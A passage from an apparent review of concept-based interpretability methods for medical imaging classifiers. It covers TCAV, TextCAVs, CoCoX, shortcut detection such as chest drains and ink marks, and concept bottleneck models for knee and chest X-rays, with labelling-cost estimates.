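In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of image collection can affect a CAV. They used one classifier, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and two public collections with concept labels, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). For each of 32 concepts, they fitted one CAV from each collection. The CAVs were accurate at detecting their concepts within their own collections, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. But the two CAVs for the same concept were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below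 0.09. The highest similarity, for "ceiling", was 0.267.

Two vectors with low similarity could still give similar TCAV scores, because different directions can rank images in much the same order when features are correlated. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors but not the scores. They did find that the explanations from a simpler method based on regression changed with the dataset. "Dog" was among the top five concepts for a corn field when they used Pascal but not ADE20k. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

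These were everyday scenes, and the study did not vary scanners or hospitals, so a radiology team can't use it to estimate how large the problem will be. It is still a reason to be cautious about using a public probe set to explain a local hospital's model. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the model's training data, and one of their experiments suggests a way to check the resemblance. They retrained only the last layer of the scene classifier to reproduce the original predictions on each collection. The retrained model matched 75.7% of them on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, which suggests that ADE20k was closer to the training data. The targets are the model's own predictions, so a developer can run this check before paying for any concept labels.

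### Entangled concepts and contradictory layers

Concepts that usually occur together are difficult to test separately. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes in which they controlled which properties went together. In one version, only triangles could be red. TCAV was then tested on the class "striped triangles", which depends on texture and shape but not colour. It gave high scores to stripes and triangles, but also to red. The network was unlikely to be relying on red, because it had correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, including those in other colours. Red scored highly because its vector also partly represented triangles.

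If nearly all the available chest X-rays with drains also show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), the vector for "chest drain" may partly represent the collapse. A high TCAV score for drains would then look like evidence that the model uses them as a shortcut, even if it correctly examines the lung edge. Comparing the drain and pneumothorax vectors can reveal the overlap, but separating them requires films with drains and no visible pneumothorax, and films of untreated pneumothorax.

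TCAV can also give different answers at different layers of the same network. In Elements, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the output for one class at one layer and lower it at the next, although linear classifiers detected the shapes with more than 93% accuracy at both layers. Part of the reason is that networks commonly replace negative values with zero between layers. A step that raises a feature from 1 to 3 then adds 2 to the value passed on, but a step from −3 to −1 adds nothing. Nicolson and colleagues show that a fixed step in one layer matches a fixed step in a later one only under conditions that real networks are unlikely to meet. They suspect that the vectors found at different layers capture different components of the concept.

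Complete disagreement between layers was uncommon, but partial disagreement was more common. For 23% of the concept and class pairs in Elements, and 14% of those in a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, at least a quarter of the layers showed the opposite direction of effect from the rest. A developer who tests only one layer wouldn't detect this.

### A melanoma model with plausible but unreliable scores

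Nicolson and colleagues then applied their checks to a melanoma classifier with an AUC of 0.91. They took clinical concepts from derm7pt, which already had expert labels, and used 70 images per concept. They also labelled three possible confounders themselves: rulers, dark corners and dark borders.

The linear classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate with random comparison images, and guessing would give 50%. Replacing the random images with images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, still well below the 80% to 90% for the confounders.

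The better comparison set caused a different problem. Its vector for "regular vascular structures" was closest to its vector for "irregular vascular structures", which should have been nearly the opposite. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because both concepts were compared with the same images, which showed lesions without vascular structures. Each vector may therefore mostly represent whether vascular structures are present and hardly at all whether they are regular.

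The TCAV scores showed little of this. Many were consistent across layers, and atypical features raised the melanoma output, as a dermatologist would hope. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could produce meaningful scores. Their result for rulers was also inconclusive. The score at one layer suggested that a ruler raised the output, and the score at another suggested that it lowered it. The two vectors' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point.

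The vectors for dark borders also had a problem with position, responding mainly to the top of the image. Randomly flipping the probe images improved the vectors' accuracy and needed no new labels. Flipping is riskier with chest X-rays, where left and right have clinical meaning.

### Concepts that do not lie in one direction

TCAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate images with a concept from images without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue in *Concept Activation Regions* that ordinary training does not ensure this. A network could place tigers, lions, zebras and cows at the four corners of a square, with tigers and zebras diagonally opposite. It could still classify all four, because a straight line can separate any one animal from the rest, but no straight line separates the two striped animals from the two plain ones. The same problem might arise for a medical finding with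 several appearances. A small pleural effusion blunts one corner of the lung, while a large one can whiten half the chest, and a network could place these X-rays in separate clusters.

Their alternative represents a concept as a region, which can have curved edges or several parts. It starts from a function κ that is large for two nearby points in the feature space and small for distant ones. With *N* positive examples *p* and *N* negative examples *n*, the concept's density at a point *z* is

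ρ(*z*) = (1/*N*) Σ κ(*z*, *p*) − (1/*N*) Σ κ(*z*, *n*).

A positive value means that *z* lies mainly among examples with the concept. For efficiency, Crabbé and van der Schaar set the region's boundary with a support vector classifier, which relies on a subset of the examples. The TCAR score is the share of a class's images that fall inside the region.

Concept activation regions were tested on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and bird photographs, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The regions identified concepts more accurately than CAVs did, especially in the deepest layers. TCAR scores also agreed better than TCAV scores with how often each concept occurred in each class. For the birds, the correlation was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV.

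TCAV uses the gradient to estimate whether a concept affects the output. TCAR counts how many images of a class appear to contain the concept, so it tracks how common the concept is in that class. If most pneumothorax films show a drain, "chest drain" will get a high TCAR score even from a network that doesn't use drains to make the diagnosis. Crabbé and van der Schaar also describe a way to extend concept vectors to curved boundaries, which would be better for testing whether the network uses the concept. Either way, a curved boundary can fit accidental patterns in a small probe set more easily than a flat one, and Crabbé and van der Schaar used 400 labelled examples per concept, many times more than Kim and colleagues.

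### Checks and the labels they need

Most of the checks that would catch these faults need more labelled images.

| Check | Fault it can reveal | Extra expert work |
|---|---|---|
| Test the CAV on images not used to fit it | A direction that fits chance differences | More images with and without the concept |
| Repeat with another hospital or scanner | A direction that represents the equipment | Both kinds of image from each source |
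| Read the comparison images | Negatives that contain the concept | A reading of images that random sampling would have supplied unread |
| Compare related and opposite concepts | Entanglement, or a poor choice of negatives | Labels for concepts the developer did not set out to test |
| Repeat at several layers | A conclusion that depends on the layer | None at first, but more images if the layers disagree |

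Twenty held-out images are too few for the first check. If a CAV classifies 15 of them correctly, its accuracy is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%, so the vector could be anywhere from nearly useless to excellent. With 75 correct out of 100, the interval narrows to between 66% and 82%.

Comparison images for a rare concept need little expert labelling, because a randomly chosen image seldom contains the concept. For a common feature of skin lesions, a random set may include many images that show the feature, and an expert has to remove them. Labelling related concepts takes less expert time if the same person records them during the same reading, but the developer has to think of them beforehand.

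At the 2% prevalence and 30 seconds per film assumed earlier, one reader needs about 42 hours to find 100 positive films, 50 to fit the CAV and 50 to test it. Finding another 50 at a second hospital raises the total to about 63 hours, or to 125 hours if the concept appears in only 0.5% of that hospital's films. In the 125-hour case, two-thirds of the time is spent finding the films needed to check whether the vector represents the concept or the hospital.

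## Testing a trained model with written descriptions

Most of the expert time TCAV requires is spent finding images that show the concept. TextCAVs avoids this search by making the concept vector from a phrase. The developer types "chest drain", and a vision-language model and a small converter turn the words into a direction in the classifier's feature space. As in TCAV, the developer then checks whether a step in that direction would raise the output for a diagnosis.

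### Connecting two feature spaces

The method starts with two trained models: the classifier the developer wants to explain (the target model) and a vision-language model. Each model converts an X-ray into its own list of numbers, called features, and the numbers in one list have no obvious relation to those in the other. Only the vision-language model can also convert a phrase into features.

In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) found that a single linear layer can convert one vision model's features into another's surprisingly well. They converted ordinary models' features into CLIP's shared image-text space and compared them with text there. In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson and colleagues also converted features in the opposite direction, to bring text into the target model's own feature space.

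They train two linear maps. Map *h* converts from the vision-language model to the target model, and map *g* converts back. Write *a* for an image's features in the target model, *p* for the same image's features in the vision-language model, and *s* for a sentence's features in the vision-language model. Training tries to make two quantities small. One is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far each converted image lands from its correct position:

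reconstruction loss = ‖*h*(*p*) − *a*‖² + ‖*g*(*a*) − *p*‖²

The double bars stand for the length of the difference between two lists. This loss can't include sentences, because the target model doesn't read text and so provides no correct position for *h*(*s*). But sentences are exactly what *h* will have to convert later. The cycle loss therefore converts features to the other space and back, and penalises any change:

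cycle loss = ‖*h*(*g*(*a*)) − *a*‖ + ‖*g*(*h*(*p*)) − *p*‖ + ‖*g*(*h*(*s*)) − *s*‖

Only the last term involves text, and it is a fairly weak check. A sentence could come back unchanged after the round trip even if *h* mapped it to the wrong place in the classifier's space, as long as *g* reversed the mistake.

### From a phrase to a number

Once *h* is ready, the vector for a phrase is *v* = *h*(*s*). The developer multiplies *v* by the gradient of the diagnosis output, as in TCAV. Nicolson and colleagues use the averaged features at the end of the network, where the gradient is the list of fixed weights for that diagnosis, so the developer can test a phrase without any film. To get the gradient from their software, the team fed the network an all-zero image, but any image would have given the same gradient.

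This layer is a bad choice for TCAV because the score can only be 0 or 1. TextCAVs ranks phrases by the size of the derivative instead of counting films.

Suppose that both models have only three features, and that *h* turns (*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃) into (2*s*₁ + *s*₃, *s*₂ + 0.5*s*₃, *s*₁ − *s*₃). The classifier's weights for atelectasis are (0.5, −0.2, 0.1). Two phrases might then give:

| Phrase | In the shared space | After *h* | Multiplied by the weights | Derivative |
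|---|---|---|---|---|
| "chest drain" | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (2.0, 0.4, −0.2) | 1.00 − 0.08 − 0.02 | 0.90 |
| "loss of lung volume" | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 1.1, −0.6) | 0.30 − 0.22 − 0.06 | 0.02 |

This invented classifier responds strongly to drains and hardly at all to a shrunken lung, which is what a collapse looks like. Part of the difference arises because the drain vector is about one and a half times as long as the shrunken-lung vector. The published formula doesn't rescale the vectors, so a phrase can rank higher just because *h* maps it to a longer vector.

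### A planted fault in a chest X-ray model

Nicolson and colleagues tested the method on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. Their target model was a ResNet-50 pretrained on everyday photographs. They then trained it on 368,945 X-rays to recognise atelectasis, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), oedema (fluid in the lungs), pleural effusion and "no finding". A program extracted the training labels from the reports, and a single radiologist labelled the 1,012 test images. The vision-language model was BiomedCLIP, trained on 15 million images and texts from scientific sources. The team used 5,000 random sentences from the findings and impression sections of the reports as candidate concepts.

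The second, biased classifier was trained on data in which every patient with atelectasis also had a support device. Devices can easily serve as a shortcut because they are easy to see. A separate network detected them with an AUC of 0.92, while the standard classifier detected atelectasis with an AUC of 0.73.

For each class, the team recorded what share of the 50 highest-ranked sentences related to that class.

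| Class | Standard classifier | Biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Atelectasis | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Oedema | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Pleural effusion | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The number of relevant sentences for atelectasis fell from 28 to 2, while the number of those about support devices rose from 13 to 44. The other classes changed much less, so the method identified the class with the fault.

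Nicolson and colleagues judged the sentences' relevance themselves, and they don't say whether they knew which classifier each list came from. For oedema, they counted a sentence as relevant if it named the condition or only implied it, for example by describing opacities in both lungs. No clinician used the tool, but the team listed an interactive session with a radiologist as future work in slides for a 2024 workshop.

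They also don't report how many of the 5,000 sentences mentioned a device. If a quarter did, a random 50 would contain about 13, and the standard classifier's result would be indistinguishable from chance. The 44 is much harder to attribute to chance. But a developer usually has only one classifier, with no sound copy for comparison, and the planted link was as strong as possible. A weaker link might produce 20 device sentences, which would be hard to distinguish from noise.

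TextCAVs was also tested in a 2024 competition whose organisers planted several faults in a classifier of everyday photographs and kept four of them secret. It came third, and the team used it to identify all four secret faults. This is closer to real debugging than finding faults the team had planted itself, although the competition involved no medical images.

### Why irrelevant sentences rank highly

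The standard classifier's lists contained some strange entries. A sentence about a nasogastric tube, which runs through the nose to the stomach, ranked highly for atelectasis, and one about a broken wire in the breastbone ranked highly for "no finding". Nicolson and colleagues give three possible reasons but couldn't tell which was responsible. The classifier may really respond to these things, which is what the method is supposed to detect, map *h* may convert some sentences badly, or the gradients themselves may be noisy.

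Noisy gradients are a slightly odd explanation here, since the gradient at this layer is a list of weights that is the same for every film. But training only has to get the weights right in directions along which real films differ. The weights can be almost arbitrary in other directions, and a vector made from text might point partly along them.

Conversion errors are a serious possibility because vision-language models tend to separate image features from text features. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, examined six such models and found a pronounced gap between the two in four of them. BiomedCLIP wasn't one of the six, but if it has a similar gap, *h* learns the correct positions from image features on one side and then has to convert sentences whose features lie on the other.

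The simplest gap would shift every sentence by the same amount. Because *h* is linear, this would add the same number to every derivative for a given diagnosis. The ranking would not change, but a concept that lowers the output could appear to raise it. Developers should therefore compare phrases with one another, including some neutral ones, rather than rely on whether a single result is positive.

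Report sentences can also be hard to interpret as concepts. One of the top five for atelectasis mentions a newly placed catheter, a smaller effusion and an improvement in the collapse, so nobody can tell which part the classifier responds to. The improvement is relative to an earlier film that the classifier never saw. Short phrases from a handwritten list would be easier to interpret. TextCAVs has no equivalent of TCAV's repeated random comparison sets, but with almost no extra effort a developer could test several wordings of the same concept and see whether they rank similarly.

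### Explaining one film with CoCoX

TextCAVs describes how a classifier treats a diagnosis in general. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (Sadashivaiah, Yan and Hendler, 2024) introduces CoCoX, which explains the result for a single X-ray. CoCoX gives a counterfactual explanation by calculating how much of each concept one would have to add to the X-ray's features, or remove from them, to change the diagnosis.

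The team collected 192 phrases. PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, supplied 174 findings, and the rest came from asking ChatGPT which visual attributes each disease shows. They put each phrase into a standard sentence ("An image of chest xray with…"), subtracted the features of the same sentence ending in "No Finding" from that sentence's features, and scaled the result to a length of 1. This removes both problems described above, since the subtraction cancels any shift common to all text and the scaling keeps any phrase from gaining by having a longer vector.

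CheXzero serves as the vision-language model. Two small neural networks, *in* and *out*, convert features from the classifier to CheXzero's space and back. If *a* is the film's features in the classifier and *c*₁ to *c*₁₉₂ are the concept directions, the altered features are

*a*′ = *out*(*in*(*a*) + *w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*₁₉₂*c*₁₉₂).

The program adjusts the weights *w* to minimise

error against the target diagnosis + 0.1 × Σ|*w*| + 0.1 × √(Σ*w*²)

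and stops when the classifier switches, for example, from "no finding" to cardiomegaly. The middle term pushes most of the weights towards zero, which keeps the explanation short. The last term limits the total change. The concepts with the largest weights form the explanation.

Sadashivaiah and colleagues first checked the method by adding the name of the disease to the list of concepts. The disease name ranked first for 98% to 100% of films, depending on the disease. However, this test used a classifier built directly on CheXzero's features, which doesn't need the two conversion networks, so the test couldn't reveal conversion errors.

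They then compared the explanations for 1,000 images with lists of features that radiologists had written for an earlier study. Before the test, they added any of these features that were missing from the concept list. For DenseNet121, an ordinary classifier, the ten highest-ranked concepts always included the one primary sign of cardiomegaly, and on average included 78% of the primary signs of effusion and 69% of those of atelectasis. The figures for secondary signs were lower, between 29% and 61%.

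High scores on this comparison show that the explanations resemble what radiologists look for, but not that the classifier uses the same features. An accurate explanation of a classifier that relied on chest drains would get a low score. The lists also include a pacemaker as a secondary sign of cardiomegaly, so reliance on a shortcut could count as a success. *LG-CAV* (2024), which also uses text to make concept vectors, has a similar weakness in one of its two quality measures, which rewards a vector for supporting the classes whose names a language model rates as similar to the concept. The planted fault in *TextCAVs* is better evidence because the correct explanation of that classifier was medically wrong.

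### A classifier as a weighted list of words

Conversion errors can't arise if the classifier uses the vision-language model's own features. In *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023) built two such classifiers with CLIP, which has no specialist medical training. One separated benign from malignant breast masses on mammograms (AUC 0.715), and the other did the same for skin lesions (AUC 0.831).

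Each classifier is a list of weights, β, that multiplies the image features. The team approximated β with the text features of 14 everyday adjectives, such as "round", "coarse" and "asymmetric":

β ≈ *c*₁*t*₁ + *c*₂*t*₂ + … + *c*₁₄*t*₁₄

Here *t* is a word's features and *c* is its weight, found by linear regression. A positive weight means the word is associated with malignancy. For breast masses, the strongest malignant words were "asymmetric" and "large", and the strongest benign ones were "round" and "symmetric". For skin lesions, "low contrast" and "coarse" indicated melanoma, while "smooth" and "round" indicated a benign lesion. Most of this agrees with what doctors learn, but "asymmetric" was moderately associated with benign skin lesions, which is the opposite of what they learn.

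The approximation was poor, with a cosine similarity between β and its reconstruction of 0.11 for the breast task and 0.10 for the skin task. Squaring these figures shows that the words account for about 1% of β's squared length. In the common versions of CLIP that fit the description, feature vectors contain 512 or 768 numbers. A random vector of that size would have an average similarity of roughly 0.13 to 0.16 with its best approximation from 14 words. The comparison is rough, since a real classifier's weights aren't random, but it gives little reason to treat the word list as a full account of the classifier.

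The words may still carry some information. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by asking 12 people with no medical background to sort 50 skin images, half of them melanomas, and then to sort them again after reading the top three words for each group. Average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 62.0%, an increase of 9.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 19.1), and nine of the 12 improved. For breast masses, accuracy stayed near chance, at 48.4% without the words and 52.4% with them.

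Everyone saw the words in the second round, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Accuracy hardly changed between the first and second halves of each round, which makes practice a less likely explanation. But no group repeated the task without the words, or with plausible words from another source. Dermatologists might gain nothing from the words, because they already know that a coarse, irregular lesion is suspicious.

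Agarwal and colleagues also used the method to look for shortcuts in the skin images. They added "marker" to the word list because doctors often draw on the skin beside a suspicious lesion. In the 10% of images that best matched the word, 45% of the lesions were malignant, compared with 32% in the rest. The word's weight was 0.11, similar to the weights of the adjectives most strongly associated with malignancy. Some of the best matches showed ruler markings instead of ink.

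### Looking for shortcuts nobody has guessed

A developer who suspects that a classifier uses drains as a shortcut can type "drain" to test for it, but the more dangerous shortcuts may be the ones nobody has thought of. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) starts from the classifier's mistakes. It converts the classifier's features into a vision-language model's space, subtracts the average for misclassified films from the average for correctly classified ones, and retrieves the 100 report sentences closest to that difference. GPT-4o, a large language model, is given these sentences and generates hypotheses about what the misclassified films may lack.

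For pneumothorax, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes. The classifier was right on about 98% of the pneumothorax films with a tube and 31% of those without one. The size of this gap is uncertain, because Ghosh and colleagues elsewhere report 60.3% for the unmodified classifier on pneumothorax patients without tubes. They raised this figure to 76.2% by retraining only the last layer, using labels from the text model.

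*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) looked for shortcuts in a melanoma classifier and checked it for the features in the ABCDE rule, which covers a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. The classifier had learned valid concepts such as a blue-white veil and irregular streaks. But it also treated red skin and blue plasters as strong evidence against melanoma, and a measuring scale as slight evidence for it.

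*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to models that answer questions about images in words. It uses a vision-language model to score hundreds of unlabelled images for each concept, then fits a direction that predicts those scores from the features of the model being explained. In effect, this is TCAV with a vision-language model replacing the expert labeller. Because it fits each direction to real images, the method doesn't need to map text into the explained model's feature space. It is fast enough to test the 20,000 most common English words, to which the team added the skin concepts from SkinCon.

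The experiments used artificial drawings and controlled what the model learned. In one experiment, a feature such as colour counted against a class during training but appeared together with that class in the test images. The method correctly identified the direction of the feature's effect in 92% of 60 trials. A simpler method, which only compares the model's outputs with the concept scores, was correct in 18%. The new method failed on concepts of position, such as left and right or top and bottom, which would be a handicap in radiology.

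On photographs of skin lesions, one of the concepts that most raised the probability of malignancy was "Purpura/Petechiae", meaning bleeding under the skin. Janizek and colleagues looked at the images that best matched the vector and saw blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. A developer who read only the label could easily have accepted it as a reasonable clinical sign. The team then drew ink-coloured dots on computer-generated pictures of skin. The dots raised the model's probability of malignancy for darker skin whether or not the prompt included worked examples, but for lighter skin only when it included none. In a chest X-ray test, the concept "wiring" turned out to mean pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads.

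### What text saves and what still costs money

The largest saving comes from not needing expert labels for each new concept. A TextCAVs user can test a concept moments after thinking of it, whereas one reader might need 42 hours to find 100 positive films for a TCAV probe set. The saving is greatest for rare concepts, because positive films are harder to find but a phrase takes no longer to type.

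Someone still has to collect the images and text that the vision-language model learns from. Radiology has large public collections and several ready-made models, so a developer there may pay nothing for this. The report sentences can come from a different hospital than the classifier's images. For example, Ghosh and colleagues used reports from MIMIC-CXR to explain a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14. Where doctors write less about their images, as with skin photographs, the developer may have to rely on a general model such as CLIP.

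Choosing a suitable vision-language model isn't easy, because it can have the same faults as the classifier. Sourget and colleagues found that five of their six models detected pneumothorax better when a drain was present. Pedersen and colleagues found signs of the same shortcut in the later layers of MedCLIP's image network. If the model has learned to associate the word "pneumothorax" with drains, its vector for "pneumothorax" may partly represent drains, much like an entangled TCAV vector. A developer also needs some expert labels to check whether the model recognises the concept at all.

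Training the maps requires computing time and many images, but no concept labels. The developer has to train new maps for each target model and, as with TCAV, needs access to that model's internal features.

Finally, an expert has to read the results. Nicolson and colleagues judged 50 sentences for each of five classes in two classifiers, or 500 in total. If each sentence takes ten seconds, this takes less than an hour and a half. A suspicious result then needs checking against images, as the ink marks showed. The developer can spend the labelling budget on the one or two concepts that look suspicious, though even those don't always need labels. Janizek and colleagues confirmed the effect of the ink by drawing it on generated pictures and watching the model's output change.

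## Building a model that diagnoses through named concepts

TCAV and TextCAVs can reveal that a classifier depends on chest drains, but the developer still has to fix the classifier. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) gives the developer more control because it calculates the diagnosis from named concepts.

### Grading arthritis from knee X-rays

Early CBMs were less accurate than ordinary networks. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it on 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people at risk of knee arthritis. Radiologists had already graded the severity of the arthritis and scored ten concepts, including bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the joint space. The team merged the two mildest grades, leaving a scale from 0 to 3.

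Write *g* for the network that predicts the concepts from an image *x*, and *f* for the model that predicts the grade from the concepts. The predicted grade is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Joint training adjusts both parts together to minimise this total over the training images:

error in the grade + λ × (sum of the errors in the concepts)

λ sets how much the concept errors count toward the total error. Suppose that on one film the grade error is 0.2 and the ten concept errors add up to 0.5. With λ = 1 the total is 0.7, and most of it comes from the concepts. With λ = 0.01 the total is 0.205, so getting the concepts right would barely reduce it.

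A developer can also train the two parts separately. In independent training, *f* learns from the radiologists' concept labels and receives predicted concepts only once the model is in use. In sequential training, the developer trains *g* first, then trains *f* on *g*'s predictions.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. The root mean square error was 0.418 of a grade with joint or sequential training, 0.435 with independent training and 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, however, the bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time with joint training and 24.0% with independent training, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. The knee task may suit a bottleneck unusually well, since radiologists use those same concepts to decide the grade.

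If the first concept takes 30 seconds to label and each further one takes three, as assumed earlier, one reader would need about 576 hours to label ten concepts on every film in the knee collection. Concept labels can partly make up for this time by reducing the number of films needed for training. Koh and colleagues found that a sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the films matched an ordinary network trained on all of them. They also point out that a doctor who already has to look at a film can add concept labels with less extra work.

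### Correcting a concept

Take an invented version of the knee model with only two concepts, each scored from 0 to 3:

grade = 0.6 × joint space narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs

The network scores a film 1 for narrowing and 3 for spurs, so the grade is 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8, or about 2. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an artefact and changes the spur score to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.6, or about 1. The model does not process the image again, so the whole change comes from the corrected concept.

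Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. However, the simulated clinician always agreed with the recorded label, and the program used separate validation films to choose which concepts to correct first. A real clinician makes mistakes and has to work out which predicted concepts are wrong.

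Corrections can also do harm. When the team trained a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing its concept scores with the correct ones slightly increased the error in the grade, because *f* had learned to use scores that no longer measured the concepts they were named after. Independent training gave the best results when the team corrected all ten concepts, because *f* was trained on true labels. Replacing the small neural network used for *f* with a linear formula made corrections less effective, although accuracy before correction was similar, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. A developer who offers clinicians this feature therefore has to test how corrections affect the grade.

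### Taking the labels from radiology reports

Radiologists have already described many of the relevant concepts in their reports. In *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2024) used these descriptions to build an early version of a model they later named ClinicXAI. A consultant radiologist read 100 reports and highlighted the phrases that would support a diagnosis. A program then searched the reports of 2,374 films, half with a lung lesion and half healthy, and recorded which phrases appeared, ignoring negated ones such as "no nodule".

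The first list had 28 concepts, and the network's top-scoring concept captured only 27.3% of the concepts in the reports. Some entries were near duplicates, such as "nodular opacity" and "nodular opacities". After the radiologist grouped the phrases into six concepts, the figure rose to 97.1%. One of the six is "unremarkable", which restates the diagnosis on a healthy film.

The team's next model, XpertXAI, uses 17 concepts to cover lung cancer, four other conditions and healthy films. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) report that the radiologist needed about 20 minutes to list the concepts, after which the program labelled 35,893 films. The VinDr-CXR readings took an estimated 450 hours.

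XpertXAI scored an F1 of 0.842 for concepts and 0.866 for diagnoses. F1 combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it always lies between them. For the ordinary network used as a comparison, the XpertXAI paper reports a precision of 0.555, a recall of 0.731 and an F1 of 0.740. That F1 is higher than both, so the figures are inconsistent and the size of XpertXAI's advantage is uncertain.

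Labels from reports are cheap but imperfect, because the program counts a finding as absent if the radiologist did not mention it. Some concepts also barely differ from the diagnosis. The only concept for cardiomegaly is "enlarged heart", which is what the word means, so that explanation gives the clinician no new information.

### One table of findings and diseases

In XpertCausal, the radiologist also records which findings go with which diseases. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) describes a table of 11 concepts by six diagnostic labels, one of them "no relevant finding". Each of the 66 cells holds a strong link, a weak link or none. An enlarged heart is strongly linked to cardiac failure and to no other label. Pleural disease is strongly linked to pleural effusion and weakly linked to four other diagnoses.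 The radiologist left 45 cells empty, and the model is not allowed to link the concept and label in those cells.

Most CBMs reason from findings to diseases. XpertCausal first calculates how likely each disease is to produce a finding:

P(finding) = 1 − (1 − *l*) × (1 − η₁) × (1 − η₂) × …

Each disease the patient has comes with an η, the strength of its link to the finding, and *l* is the chance of the finding without any of these diseases. Training starts from the strengths in the table and adjusts them. Suppose effusion has a link of strength 0.8 to pleural disease and *l* is 0.05. A patient with an effusion then shows pleural disease with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.81, and a patient with no listed disease shows it with probability 0.05.

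Bayes' rule turns this round. If 10% of patients have an effusion and we ignore the other diseases, the probability of effusion when the finding is present is

(0.81 × 0.1) / (0.81 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.64.

The full model does this for every combination of diagnoses, using the probabilities of all 11 concepts.

XpertCausal reached an average AUC of 0.797, compared with 0.763 for a version that learned its own links without the radiologist's table, 0.736 for a retrained XpertXAI and 0.683 for an ordinary network. The version without the table learned a fairly strong link (0.46) from pneumothorax to "unremarkable", which makes no medical sense and which the table rules out. A report that describes a pneumothorax may still call the heart unremarkable, which could explain the link.

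The ordinary network is a weak baseline, since CheXzero averaged 0.889 on five findings, though on different films and labels. The same phrase-matching program produced both the concept labels and the diagnosis labels, so the results measure how well the model predicts what the reports contain. A finding that the radiologist missed counts as absent in both sets of labels.

### Using every statement in the reports

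Concept lists can be far longer than 11 entries. In *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) trained a system called ACT on CT scans and reports from 38,317 patients and extracted 376,194 distinct statements from the reports. A vision-language model scores how well each statement matches a scan. ACT multiplies each statement's text features by its match score and adds the results into one list of numbers that describes the scan. A linear classifier then predicts a diagnosis code from those numbers.

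ACT's classifier has no separate input for each concept, so ACT is not a strict CBM. But a developer can compare the classifier's weights with the features of each statement to see which statements' features point in the same direction as the weights. The developer can also recalculate the scan's description from an approved subset of statements. The clinical input is a set of rules about which statements count as evidence for a condition, with no image labels. The median approved subset contained 1,744 statements, less than 0.5% of the total.

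### Concepts from text prompts

Label-free bottlenecks need no reports from the hospital either. In the versions Rafferty and colleagues describe, a large language model proposes concepts for each disease, and CLIP scores every image against them. This can be done without an expert, but an expert should at least read the list, because language models tend to propose concepts that are not visible in an image. For instance, "chest pain" would be useless for an X-ray model.

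*Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared several concept bottleneck models (CBMs) on images of breast lesions. A label-free CBM reached an AUC of 0.600 on ultrasound and 0.700 on mammograms, while a CBM built on CLIP and trained with concept labels reached 0.918 and 0.818. Missing labels don't explain the whole gap, since AdaCBM, a label-free model that adapts CLIP's features to medical images, reached 0.879 and 0.756. These figures measure only the diagnosis, so checking the concept scores requires a separate comparison with expert labels.

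### How common each concept is in each disease

An expert who cannot label thousands of images may still know that most melanomas have an atypical pigment network. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis*, Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026) use the frequency of each concept in each class to train a network, a method they call the Prior-guided Concept Predictor. The method needs 16 frequencies for PH2, which has 200 skin images, two classes and eight concepts, and 145 for WBCatt, which has 10,198 images of white blood cells, five cell types and 29 concepts.

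During training, the method knows each image's diagnosis and draws pretend concept labels at random in the stated proportions. It uses them to strengthen some of the network's features. It also penalises the network when its average prediction for a disease strays from the stated frequency. For a frequency *p* and an average prediction *q*, the penalty contains the term

*p* × log(*p*/*q*).

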